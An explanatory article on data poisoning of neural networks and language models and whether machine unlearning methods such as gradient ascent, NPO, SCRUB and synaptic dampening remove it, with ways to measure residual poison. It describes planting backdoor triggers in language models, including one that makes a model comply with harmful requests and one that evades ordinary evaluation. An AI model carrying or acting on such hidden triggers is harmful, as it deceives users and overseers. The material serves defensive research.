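# Whether machine unlearning removes the effects of data poisoning, and how to measure what remains

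## What would it mean to remove poisoned data from a model?

In data poisoning, an attacker alters or adds training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. Machine unlearning is a family of techniques that try to remove the influence of chosen training examples from an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Most early work on unlearning was motivated by privacy laws that let people ask a company to delete their data, but researchers often propose using it to remove poison too. This raises the question of whether a developer who knows which examples are poisoned can remove their effect from the model, and how anyone could tell.

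Removing the effects of poisoned data is difficult partly because of how training works. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, billions in a large language model. Training usually starts from random parameter values and adjusts them by gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm takes a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model's outputs are far from the desired ones. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. This update is written θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, ℓ for the loss on the batch and η for the step size. Each example shifts the parameters a little, rather than being stored in any single one. Because every step starts where the last one ended,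 an early example also changes the gradients that later examples produce. If a developer recorded the shifts due to one poisoned example and subtracted them at the end, the result would therefore generally differ from the model that training without that example would have produced.

### Kinds of poisoning

An indiscriminate attack lowers a model's overall accuracy. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an early example in which researchers wrote spam messages containing long runs of words that appear in legitimate mail. A filter trained on those messages began to flag legitimate mail as spam. Newer attacks calculate how to alter the training data. In the one used in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025), the attacker first picks a set of parameters with poor accuracy,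 then perturbs training examples until the gradient at that point vanishes, so that gradient descent can stop there. Developers can usually notice an indiscriminate attack because it lowers their standard accuracy figures.

In label flipping, the simplest technique, the attacker supplies examples with wrong labels, such as photographs of cats marked "dog". According to NIST, ruining a whole model this way may require mislabeling a large share of the training data, but a few flipped labels can change the answer on a particular input. The attacker must control the labels, though, and a person who looks through the data may spot the mistakes.

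Clean-label poison avoids that weakness, since its input is only slightly altered and its label stays correct. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used it for a targeted attack, one that changes the model's answer on a single chosen input. Suppose the attacker wants the model to call a certain photograph of a fish a dog. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a dog, the base image, and searches for a nearly identical image x that makes the following sum as small as possible:

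‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the target (the fish), b is the base image (the dog), and f gives the network's internal representation of an image just before its final classifying layer. The first term brings the poison's representation close to the fish's. The second keeps the poison looking like the dog to a human eye, and β balances the two. A reviewer would correctly label the poison "dog". When training fits that label, the boundary between the two classes moves to put the poison on the dog side, and the fish ends up there too because its representation is close to the poison's.

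In a test on a dog-versus-fish classifier, a single poison image made the classifier mislabel the target photograph in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. Accuracy on the other test images, 99.5% before the attack, fell by 0.2% on average. The setting favoured the attacker because Shafahi and colleagues trained only the final layer, which had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training examples (1,801). When they trained all the layers of a different network, they needed about 50 poison images per target, and the attack succeeded at most 60% of the time.

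A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted several backdoors in language models, each triggered by three unusual words in a row. After "Toska Meraki Tartle", the model stops what it was writing and continues with "MY NAME IS BOB"; after another triple, it switches from English to French. Without the trigger, the model writes as before, so an ordinary evaluation is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

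### How many poisoned samples a language model needs

Language models train on text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Earlier studies of poisoning in pretraining (the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Large models train on so much text that even this percentage is an enormous amount, so under this assumption larger models would be somewhat harder to poison.

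Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by fixing the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

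Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of normal text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The team tested this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and it is very high for gibberish. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

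The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. It did not work with 100 documents. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not visibly weaken the attack. One likely reason is that larger models also learn more from each example.

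The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. For a given number of poisoned examples, this rate changed little when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

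These results cover simple backdoors and models of at most 13 billion parameters, and the team did not check whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, that such a backdoor can survive clean post-training, with a success rate that rises with model size.

The near-constant count does not apply to every kind of poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied indiscriminate damage, measured as the rise in perplexity on clean text, and found that it depends on the share of poisoned text. The damage grows roughly as a power of that share, Δ ≈ C·(share)^a. Their theory gives a = 2 for well-behaved cases, so that doubling the share would quadruple the damage, but the exponents they measured were not whole numbers and varied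 with model size and training time. The difference between the two kinds of attack seems natural, because an attacker who wants to spoil a model's general command of language has to compete with all the clean text, while one who uses a rare trigger has little to compete with, since clean text contains hardly any examples of what should follow it.

### The forget set and the retrained model

A developer may learn of poison only after training, perhaps because a user reports strange output or an audit finds a tampered source. By then, filtering the data can't fix the model already in use. The sure remedy is to delete the poisoned examples and retrain from scratch. For the 13-billion-parameter model above, that would mean repeating the training on the other 99.99984% of the text to remove 250 documents, then redoing any later fine-tuning. If more poison were found a month later, the developer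 would have to start over. Even Souly and colleagues, who were studying pretraining, ran their second set of experiments from half-trained public models because full runs cost too much. A cheaper update to the existing model is therefore appealing.

To say what such an update should achieve, the literature divides the training data D in two. The forget set S holds the examples whose influence the developer wants to remove, here the poison. The retain set, written D∖S, is everything else. The standard of comparison is the retrained model, a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. (The standard has a gap when the developer has found only part of the poison, because the retrained model then still learns from the rest.)

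Training is partly random. The starting values and the order of the batches vary from run to run, so retraining ten times gives ten slightly different models, and a sensible definition has to compare distributions of models. Exact unlearning is a procedure whose output has the same distribution as retraining without the forget set. Approximate unlearning is a cheaper update meant to come close to it. How close is close enough can be put in numbers, as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, do with a definition from Neel and colleagues (2021). An unlearning algorithm U satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if both of these inequalities hold:

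Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

A is the learning algorithm, so A(D) is the original model and A(D∖S) the retrained one. U takes the original model, the forget set and the training data, and returns the unlearned model. Pr is the probability over the random choices in each procedure. R is a region in the space of possible parameter values, and the inequalities must hold for every R, every training set and every forget set. ε (epsilon) limits the factor by which the two probabilities may differ, and δ (delta) allows a small additional difference. The inequalities take their form from differential privacy, a theory of how much a published result can reveal about one person's data.

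For example, suppose R is the set of all parameter values that make a model respond to a certain backdoor trigger. Suppose also that 0.5% of retrained models would respond to it by chance, and that δ is zero. With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so at most about 0.55% of unlearned models may respond to the trigger. With ε = 5, the factor is about 148 and the limit is about 74%, which is hardly a guarantee. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact.

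The definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning describes an algorithm, so nobody can confirm that it holds by examining a single model. Confirming it takes a mathematical proof about the algorithm, or at least many runs to compare. Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that many unlearning methods are heuristics without such a proof. For those methods, the only evidence that the poison is gone comes from measurement.

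### Influence as a counterfactual

The influence of a training example is usually defined counterfactually, as the difference between the actual model and the model that training without that example would have produced. Residual influence is the part of that difference that remains after unlearning.

The simplest case is the effect of an example on itself. The memorization score, which Feldman introduced in 2020, is defined for a training example with input xᵢ and label yᵢ as

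mem(i) = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ when i is in the training data] − Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ when i is left out]

where f is the trained model and the probabilities again run over the randomness of training. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate it with a picture of a cat that carries the label "chair". A model trained on the picture can fit the label. A model trained without it would have no reason to call that cat a chair. If, say, 95 of 100 models of the first sort answered "chair" and none of the second sort did, the score would be 0.95. For a typical cat with the label "cat" the score is close to zero, because the other cats in the training data suffice to get it right. Computing the score directly means training many models with and without each example, and a survey of the field, *SoK* (2023), accordingly describes cheaper estimates from models trained on random subsets of the data.

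Cross-influence uses the same subtraction to measure how much including example i in training changes the probability of a correct answer on another example j. For most pairs, the change is very small. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that every individual training example had close to zero influence on a randomly chosen news article from outside the training data, and presents this as the normal case.

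A single poisoned example can have a large influence on a prediction. In the dog-and-fish experiment, the target was almost always classified correctly without the poison image and never with it, so that image's cross-influence on the target is near −1. Its memorization score should also be high, since a clean model would tend to classify the disguised dog as a fish. In the language model experiments, however, 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor and 100 were not, so removing any one of the 250 would probably change very little. Each document might therefore appear harmless when scored alone. It is more useful in that case to measure how the model would differ without the whole group, which the definition allows if we leave out the set S instead of the single example i.

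### Why failure on the forget set proves little

A model can classify most of the forget set correctly without having trained on it, so checking whether an unlearned model gets the forget set wrong is a misleading test. In *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed a random 10% of the training images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and retrained an image classifier (a ResNet-18) without them. The retrained model misclassified 431 of the removed images, or 8.62%. Its error on the ordinary test images was about the same, at 8.17%, as expected, since both sets were new to the model and showed the same kinds of objects. An unlearned model that misclassified all the removed images would therefore be further from the retrained model than one that misclassified about 8% of them.

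How often a model should fail on the forget set after unlearning also depends on what the developer removes. *CUFG* (2025), a paper on a newer unlearning method, reports that a retrained CIFAR-10 classifier got 8.04% of the forget set wrong when that set was a random tenth of the images, and 100% when it was an entire class. The second figure is expected, because a model trained without any images labeled "frog" cannot learn to use that label. Pawelczyk and colleagues add that if the forget set consists of examples the original model already got wrong, nobody can predict what the retrained model will do with them. They also note that a model may do badly on the forget set for unrelated reasons, such as general damage, and still retain information about it.

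Forget-set accuracy also does not measure the harm from poison, which lies in the cross-influence on inputs outside the forget set, such as the one fish photograph or any user prompt containing the trigger. An update could make a model reject every poisoned dog picture and leave the fish misclassified. The usual replacement for forget-set accuracy is membership inference, a test that infers from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. But its common form also uses only the model's loss on the forgotten examples.

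## How do unlearning methods change a model?

The approximate methods tested against poison start from the poisoned model and briefly adjust its parameters. They differ mainly in whether they need the retain set, the forget set or both, and this choice limits what a method can do about poison, however well it is tuned. Most of these methods date from 2021 to 2024 and grew out of work on privacy, but papers from 2025 and 2026 still test them.

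### How much computation a method may use

An unlearning method that takes more computation than retraining is useless, so experimenters often set a limit. Pawelczyk and colleagues gave each method up to 10% of the computation used in the original training, and also tried 4%, 6% and 8%. They took the idea from Google's unlearning challenge at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. Their image classifier had trained for 100 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), so each method got at most 10. Their language model had been fine-tuned on film reviews for 10 epochs, so each method got at most one. The much longer pretraining was not counted.

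The 10% limit has no theoretical basis. Pawelczyk and colleagues call it generous, since a tenth of the cost of training a large model is still a lot of money. For the 13-billion-parameter model described earlier, it would mean processing about 26 billion tokens to remove 250 documents. But a method that fails within the limit might succeed with more time, so its failure shows only that it can't replace retraining at a tenth of the compute.

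Other studies are less strict about how long unlearning can take. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) reported an average of 49.9 minutes for retraining and between 1.8 and 33.2 minutes for the unlearning methods they tested, so the slowest took about two thirds as long as retraining.

### Methods that use only the retain set

The simplest method is to delete the poison from the training data and continue ordinary training from the poisoned model, using only the retain set. Pawelczyk and colleagues call this gradient descent (GD). Other papers call it fine-tuning or catastrophic forgetting, after the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned from data that no longer appears in training. The argument for GD is that removing a few examples should hardly move the point where the loss is lowest, so a few more steps should be enough to reach the new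 one. Neel and colleagues (2021) turned this argument into a proof for convex models, where all low points of the loss are equally low, and for some simple non-convex ones. But the loss of a deep network has many separate low points, and the model at the one nearest the starting point may still be poisoned.

Gradient descent (GD) on the retain set barely changes a backdoored classifier that already gets every clean image right with near certainty, because its loss and gradient on that set are close to zero. No retained image contains the trigger, so training doesn't penalize the response to it, and the backdoor can only fade as a side effect of other changes. How much the model changes also depends on the training settings. Pawelczyk and colleagues used a small step size (0.001) for 2 to 10 epochs. Goel and colleagues ran the original training procedure, which had taken 4,000 or 6,000 steps,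 for another 1,000. This took 10.5 minutes, about a fifth of the time for retraining.

Noisy gradient descent (NGD) adds random noise to each step:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η·(gₜ(θₜ) + ξₜ)

Here θₜ are the parameters at step t, gₜ is the gradient on a retain-set batch, and ξₜ is Gaussian noise drawn anew at each step, with variance σ², which Pawelczyk and colleagues set to 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁶. The noise also moves the parameters in directions where the gradient on clean data is zero. It may therefore gradually remove a backdoor that GD would leave intact, while the clean gradients repair the damage to ordinary accuracy. But the method doesn't locate the poison, so it adds the same level of noise to every parameter, and a larger σ² also does more harm to useful abilities.

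DP-SGD, a standard way of training with differential privacy, uses a similar update. A 2026 survey of 187 works, also titled *SoK* (for "systematization of knowledge"), describes noisy fine-tuning on the retain set as a route to certified unlearning for deep networks, which comes with a formal guarantee. The guarantee depends on conditions such as how much noise the developer adds, so running NGD is not enough to provide one.

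Two methods save compute by changing only the last k layers of the network, those nearest the output, and freezing the rest. CFk, short for catastrophically forgetting the last k layers, continues to train them on the retain set. EUk, short for exact unlearning of the last k layers, resets them to random values and retrains them. Pawelczyk and colleagues used k = 3 for both. A larger k removes more of what the model learned but takes more compute.

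Whether EUk is exact depends on which layers trained on the poison. In the dog-and-fish experiment, the victim model trained only its final layer, on top of a network that had not been trained on the poison. Resetting that layer and training it without the poison image would be the same as retraining, so EUk with k = 1 would be exact. If all the layers trained on the poison, however, the layers that EUk leaves frozen may already represent the fish much like a dog, or respond strongly to a trigger. The new final layers then learn from those representations. In language models, EUk also discards values learned in pretraining, which a small fine-tuning set cannot rebuild. Pawelczyk and colleagues suspect that this is why EUk damaged their model's ability to generate text.

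GD, NGD, CFk and EUk train only on the retain set, which excludes the known poisoned examples. They therefore cannot target the poison's influence, and any influence that the clean data do not contradict may survive. They also assume that the retain set is clean. Goel and colleagues point out that if it still contains undiscovered poison, a method that relies on it keeps training the model on the attack.

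### Methods that use the forget set

Gradient ascent (GA) applies the training update in reverse to the poisoned examples:

θ ← θ + η∇ℓ(θ), with ℓ computed on a batch from the forget set

Each step raises the loss on the poison, making the model less likely to predict the poison's labels. Pawelczyk and colleagues trace the idea to Graves and colleagues (2021), who stored the parameter updates from the original training and later reversed those that involved the forget set. Storing the updates takes enormous memory for a large model, and, as explained earlier, subtracting them does not reproduce the retrained model. Jang and colleagues (2022) therefore computed new gradients on the finished model, and researchers now test this version.

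GA takes little compute. When 750 of 50,000 training images are poisoned, a pass through the forget set takes 1.5% as much compute as a full epoch. GA also works for a developer who no longer has the rest of the training data. Its main weakness is that it has no natural stopping point. The usual loss on an example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the example's label, and this loss grows without limit as p approaches zero.

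Gradient ascent (GA) starts slowly and continues at nearly full strength after the model has practically given up the poisoned label. In a standard classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to the label's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that label. The gradient is therefore only 0.01 when p = 0.99, but grows to 0.99 once p has fallen to 0.01. Because poisoned and clean examples share the same parameters, these continued updates also damage the model's performance on clean examples. Pawelczyk and colleagues used step sizes 100 to 200 times smaller for GA than for gradient descent.

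GA also moves the model away from the wrong label without specifying the right one. This hardly matters with two classes, because moving away from the wrong label leads to the right one, as Goel and colleagues note for a medical dataset with two labels. With ten classes, the model could move toward any of the nine other labels.

In a clean-label attack, the disguised dog picture has the correct label "dog", so GA trains the model to stop giving a correct answer. This might also stop the model from classifying the fish as a dog, because the fish's representation lies close to the poison's and may move with it. But the fish photograph is not in the forget set, so GA affects it only indirectly, and the same training may cause errors on ordinary dogs.

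For language models, the forget set consists of documents, and GA raises the loss on every token in them, even though a poisoned document may be mostly harmless. The pretraining poison described earlier, for example, began with normal text, so GA would make that text less likely along with the trigger and the gibberish.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) tames GA by weakening the push as it takes effect. *Negative Preference Optimization*, the 2024 paper that introduced it, presents it as a "simple drop-in fix" for the GA loss. It starts from direct preference optimization, a way of training language models on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO treats the text in the forget set as the rejected answer and drops the preferred one. The loss to minimize is

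L = (2/β) · average of log(1 + r^β), where r = π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives to the forget-set text y after the prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the model gave it before unlearning. The ratio r starts at 1 and falls as the model forgets. Differentiating the loss gives the GA gradient multiplied by a weight:

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

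At the start w is 1, so the first NPO step is the same as a GA step. Once the text has become a hundred times less likely (r = 0.01), the weight is about 0.02 with β = 1, which almost eliminates the push, but still about 0.77 with β = 0.1. A smaller β therefore makes NPO behave more like GA. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which uses β = 0.9, notes that the two coincide in the limit as β approaches zero. The loss also cannot fall below zero, which *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits with keeping the process stable. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) still uses NPO as a test case and stresses that the loss does not specify what the model should answer instead.

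This matters when the poison consists of false statements. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on passages with false claims about famous people, then tried to undo the damage. If a passage says that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States, NPO makes "United States" less likely but doesn't train the model to answer "South Africa". The correct answer can return only if the model still holds it from earlier training.

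Rezaei and colleagues also tested a method that they call KL, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y)·log(P(y)/Q(y))

The sum runs over all possible answers y, and the divergence is zero when P and Q are identical. If P gives "dog" 90% and "fish" 10% while Q gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.37. If Q instead gives "dog" 10% and "fish" 90%, it is about 1.76. In the KL method, P is the current model's next-token distribution and Q is the corrupted model's distribution before unlearning. The method maximizes the divergence between them on the forget set.

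Maximizing the KL divergence from the corrupted model is an odd objective on its own. The divergence is largest when the model puts all its probability on the token that the corrupted model considered least likely, which would usually be nonsense. The two models are identical at the start, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, and some other part of the training has to move the model before the KL term has any effect. The KL method also pushes the model away from whatever the corrupted model would have predicted, right or wrong, rather than from the poisoned text itself, as GA does.

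A method that uses only the forget set has no information about the abilities it should preserve. Rezaei and colleagues therefore added a second term to all three losses (GA, NPO and KL). This term is a constant λ times the next-token loss on a sample of C4, a large collection of web text. The sample substitutes for the retain set and protects general fluency, but it may contain nothing about the people in the poisoned passages.

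### Methods that use both sets

NegGrad+, which appears as NGP in some figures, combines GD and GA in a single loss:

β · (average loss on the retain set) − (1 − β) · (average loss on the forget set)

In NegGrad+, β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between keeping and forgetting. It is unrelated to the β in NPO. Pawelczyk and colleagues used 0.999, which gives the retain set 999 times the weight of the forget set. The retain set needs much more weight because the forget loss can still grow without limit. Even at 0.999, raising the average forget loss by 1 offsets an increase of about 0.001 in the average retain loss. The clean data can repair damage as it occurs, and Pawelczyk and colleagues describe NegGrad+ as more stable than GA.

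SCRUB comes from Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*. It uses two copies of the poisoned model. One copy, the teacher, stays fixed. The other, the student, learns to match the teacher on the retain set and to differ from it on the forget set. With d(x) for the divergence KL(teacher‖student) on input x, the student minimizes

α · (average d on the retain set) + γ · (average loss on the retain set) − (average d on the forget set)

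where α and γ are constants. Kurmanji and colleagues arrived at this in stages. When they used only the forget term, the student got worse on the retain set as well. When they minimized the whole expression at once, the loss oscillated, apparently because the two aims interfered with each other. They settled on alternating between them. An epoch on the forget set increases the divergence, an epoch on the retain set restores the student's performance, and a few more retain-set epochs at the end repair what is left. Goel and colleagues ran 1,000 steps and used the forget set only during the first 200. This took 16.9 minutes, compared with 10.5 for the same number of steps of plain fine-tuning, presumably because the teacher also has to process the data.

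Kurmanji and colleagues argue that the right amount of forgetting depends on its purpose. For privacy, the error on the forget set should match a retrained model's, since an unusually high error can reveal that someone deleted the example. They added a "rewind" step for this case. The developer saves the student after each epoch, measures the final student's error on new examples of the same kind as the forget set, and goes back to the saved version whose forget-set error is closest to that error.

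For harmful or biased data, Kurmanji and colleagues want to maximize error on the forget set because they think a model should never reproduce those labels. This goal suits poisoned images with wrong labels but not clean-label poison, since a retrained model might well give those images the same labels.

SCRUB is still among the methods that researchers examine, for instance in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025).

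The "bad teacher" method, from Chundawat and colleagues (2023), trains a student model to imitate two teachers. The student copies the original model on the retain set and an untrained network with random parameters on the forget set, because a model that has learned nothing about an example should respond to it as an untrained network would. The method is slow. Goel and colleagues needed 33.2 minutes for 1,000 steps, perhaps because it runs two teachers.

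An untrained network is a poor substitute for a retrained one, though. In one attack, Goel and colleagues turned 0.3% of an image's pixels white as a trigger and changed its label to a fixed class. A model that had never learned the trigger would still recognize most of these pictures, because the object in them is intact. Bad teacher instead pushes the model's answers towards randomness, which Goel and colleagues conclude conflicts with the goal of correcting the model.

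More recent papers still use the method as a baseline. *RULER* (2026) tests a version that has only the random teacher and uses the true labels to preserve performance on the retain set. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), bad teacher reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero for eight of the ten classes tested, but a relearning attack then restored it to at least 70% for all ten. Those experiments removed whole classes rather than poison, but they suggest that the method can suppress an answer without removing the underlying information from the model.

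NegGrad+, SCRUB and bad teacher can work against the poison while protecting clean accuracy, but they have no access to the retrained model's outputs on the inputs that the attacker cares about. They change the model's output on the poisoned examples, and the change then has to carry over to other inputs. This seems more plausible for a backdoor, where the forget set contains the trigger, than for a targeted attack, where the target is in neither the forget set nor the retain set.

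### Selective Synaptic Dampening

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) involves no further training. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, shrink the weights that are much more important to the forget set than to the data as a whole. They measure a weight's importance by its entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. In practice, they take the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label with respect to that weight, square it and average over the examples. A weight scores high if a small change to it would greatly alter the model's predictions on those examples.

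Write F for a weight's importance on the forget set and D for its importance on all the training data. The rule is:

- If F > αD, multiply the weight by λD/F or by 1, whichever is smaller.
- Otherwise, leave the weight alone.

The selection threshold α sets which weights count as specialized, and the dampening constant λ controls how much they shrink. Suppose a weight has F = 50 and D = 2, with α = 10 and λ = 1. Since 50 is greater than 10 × 2 = 20, SSD selects the weight and multiplies it by 1 × 2/50 = 0.04, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.02. With λ = 10, it would keep 40% of its value instead of 4%. If F were 15, SSD would leave the weight unchanged.

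Foster and colleagues explain the rule by starting from a cruder one, which zeroes every weight that has any importance for the forget set. That would destroy the model, because nearly all weights have some importance for both sets. Adding the threshold protects the shared weights. Shrinking weights in proportion, rather than deleting them, means that a weight just above the threshold changes less than one far above it.

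SSD needs the forget set and the importances for the full training data. The developer can compute these importances once and store them, after which the method no longer needs the full training data. In tests by Goel and colleagues, SSD took 1.8 minutes, less than 4% of the time for retraining. Choosing α and λ takes additional work. Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations for each result, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't simply pick the one that best removes the backdoor. They instead chose using two equally weighted figures, the accuracy on a validation set and the share of forget-set examples whose predicted class had changed.

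SSD assumes that the poison depends on a small number of specialized weights. If it depends on weights that also matter for clean data, the threshold protects them and the poison remains. Lowering the threshold damages the model. Later variants such as Potion adapt the method to poison, but the basic rule can only shrink weights. If the poison has pulled a weight towards zero that clean training would have made large, SSD cannot restore it.

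## How can a test show that poison is still acting?

Researchers who study unlearning usually plant the poison themselves, so they know what effect to look for. Pawelczyk and colleagues follow the same four steps for every kind of poison. They mix poisoned examples into the training data, train a model and measure the poison's effect on it, run an unlearning method with all the poisoned examples as the forget set, and measure the effect again. The measurement before unlearning is necessary because if a test finds no effect in the poisoned model, finding none after unlearning doesn't show that the unlearning worked.

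### Behavioural tests

The most direct test is to check whether the model still does what the attacker wanted. For indiscriminate poison, that means measuring accuracy on ordinary test data. When Pawelczyk and colleagues poisoned 750 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, the classifier's test accuracy was 81.67%. With 1,250 poisoned images, it was 69.62%. A model retrained without the poison reached about 89%. An unlearned model with 85% accuracy would have recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the 750 poisoned images. We can't tell from accuracy alone why the rest is missing. Some poison may remain, or the unlearning method may have removed it but damaged the model.

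For targeted poison, the experimenter checks whether the model still gives the chosen input the attacker's label. A retrained model will occasionally do this by chance. If it gets 10% of images wrong and spreads its errors evenly over nine wrong labels, it will give a particular wrong label about 1% of the time. Each target gives only a yes or no result, so the experimenter needs many of them. Targets on which the attack failed before unlearning are unusable, because there is no effect to remove. Pawelczyk and colleagues tried their targeted attack on 100 randomly chosen test images, and it failed in 71.2% of cases.

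A yes-or-no result also hides partial unlearning. Suppose the poisoned model assigns a 99% probability to "dog" for the picture of a fish, and unlearning reduces this to 49%. The model now classifies the picture as "fish", so the experimenter counts the target as repaired, although a retrained model might have assigned "dog" a probability of 1%. Recording the probability as well as the answer would reveal the difference.

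After a real attack, the developer may not know which input to test, because the forget set does not include the target. With a backdoor, a developer who has found enough poisoned examples may be able to work out the trigger from them.

To test for a backdoor, researchers measure the attack success rate on inputs that contain the trigger. In the language experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues, the trigger was the word "Disney" in a film review. They flipped the labels of the 355 training reviews that contain the word, and 58 test reviews also contain it. With only 58 test cases, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 6.6 percentage points, so small differences between unlearning methods are weak evidence that one works better than another.

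The attack success rate of a retrained model is usually above zero, because a clean model sometimes gives the attacker's label for reasons unrelated to the poison. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) measured how often this happens with triggers the model has never trained on. The rate was 7.75% for CIFAR-10 (ten classes), 26.49% for a news classifier (four topics), and 0.08% for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). On CIFAR-10, an attack success rate of 8% after unlearning would therefore be as good as retraining, but on ImageNet it would be about a hundred times too high.

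### The standard membership test

Behavioural tests look for one known effect. Membership inference is more general, since it asks whether the model still treats the forgotten examples as training data. The standard version uses a loss threshold τ (tau):

guess "member" if ℓ(θ, z) ≤ τ, and "non-member" otherwise

Here ℓ(θ, z) is the model's loss on the example z. Training lowers the loss on the examples it uses, so a very low loss suggests that the model has trained on z.

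To set the threshold, the tester computes the loss on many examples that the model has not trained on, and picks τ so that 1% of these losses fall at or below it. This fixes the false positive rate at 1%. The true positive rate is the share of the forget set with losses at or below τ. After exact unlearning, the forgotten examples are as new to the model as the others, so both rates should be 1%, and they should match at every other threshold too.

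Testers prefer a low false positive rate because it makes a positive result informative. Suppose the tester checks equal numbers of members and non-members. If the test flags 60% of the members and 50% of the non-members, only 55% of the flagged examples are members, barely more than the 50% expected from random guessing. If it flags 10% of the members and 1% of the non-members, 91% of the flagged examples are members, even though the test misses 90% of the members.

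If the forget set consists of mislabeled images, the tester also has to use mislabeled images as the non-members, ones that the model has never seen. A retrained model would have a high loss on mislabeled images, such as the cat with the label "chair", so its true positive rate would be near zero if the non-members were ordinary photographs. An unlearned model with a rate of 1% might then look perfect while still retaining some of the false labels.

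Even with the right comparison, the loss threshold is not a sensitive test. A good classifier is nearly certain about many new images, so their loss is close to zero, as it is for most training images. A threshold that only 1% of new images fall below must therefore be extremely low, and a typical training image may not fall below it either.

### The Gaussian poisoning test

Pawelczyk and colleagues designed a poison that is easier to detect. They add random noise to some training inputs, keep a record of it, and later look for its trace in the model. The procedure is as follows:

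1. Choose P training examples at random. For each, draw a noise vector ξ (xi), with an independent value for every coordinate of the input, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ε². Replace the input x with x + ξ, leave the label unchanged and store ξ.
2. Train the model on all the data, including the noisy examples.
3. Run the unlearning method with the noisy examples as the forget set.
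4. For each of them, return to the clean input x and compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input rather than the parameters.
5. Compute the score I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖).

The inner product ⟨g, ξ⟩ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. It is far from zero when they point in similar or opposite directions. Dividing by ε and by the length of g puts the scores from all examples on the same scale. Here ε is the standard deviation of the noise, not the ε in (ε, δ)-unlearning. For the image classifier, Pawelczyk and colleagues used P = 750 and ε² = 0.32. They couldn't add noise to words, so for film reviews they added it to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, with ε² = 0.1. They also computed the scores before unlearning, as the four-step protocol requires.

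Training lowers the loss at the noisy image x + ξ, so the noise should leave a trace. If the model has learned anything specific to that image, the loss should decrease from x toward x + ξ. The gradient g points in the direction that increases the loss, so its inner product with ξ should tend to be negative.

If the model is independent of the noise, the score follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. To see why, treat g as a fixed vector with coordinates g₁ to g_d. The inner product is then

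⟨g, ξ⟩ = g₁ξ₁ + g₂ξ₂ + … + g_dξ_d

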